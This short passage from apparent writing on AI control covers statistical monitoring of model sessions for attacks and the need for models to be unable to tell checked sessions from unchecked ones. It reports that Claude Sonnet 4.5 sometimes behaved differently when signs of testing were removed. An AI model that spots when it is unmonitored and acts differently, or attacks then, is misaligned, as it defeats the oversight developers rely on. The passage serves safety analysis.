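The company could do better by blocking harmful actions in every session at first and relaxing the checks later, as long as the model can't tell when they stop. If the company sees no attacks in 3,000 independent sessions, it can be 95 percent confident that the attack rate is below about 0.1 percent. That could still mean about 1,000 attacks over the next million unchecked sessions. To rule out a single attack with reasonable confidence, the company would need many millions of sessions without one, and the model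 would have to be unable to tell those sessions from the dangerous ones.

Realistic tests would deserve more trust if a model behaved the same when developers removed signs of a test or suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior sometimes changed under these conditions in Anthropic's tests.
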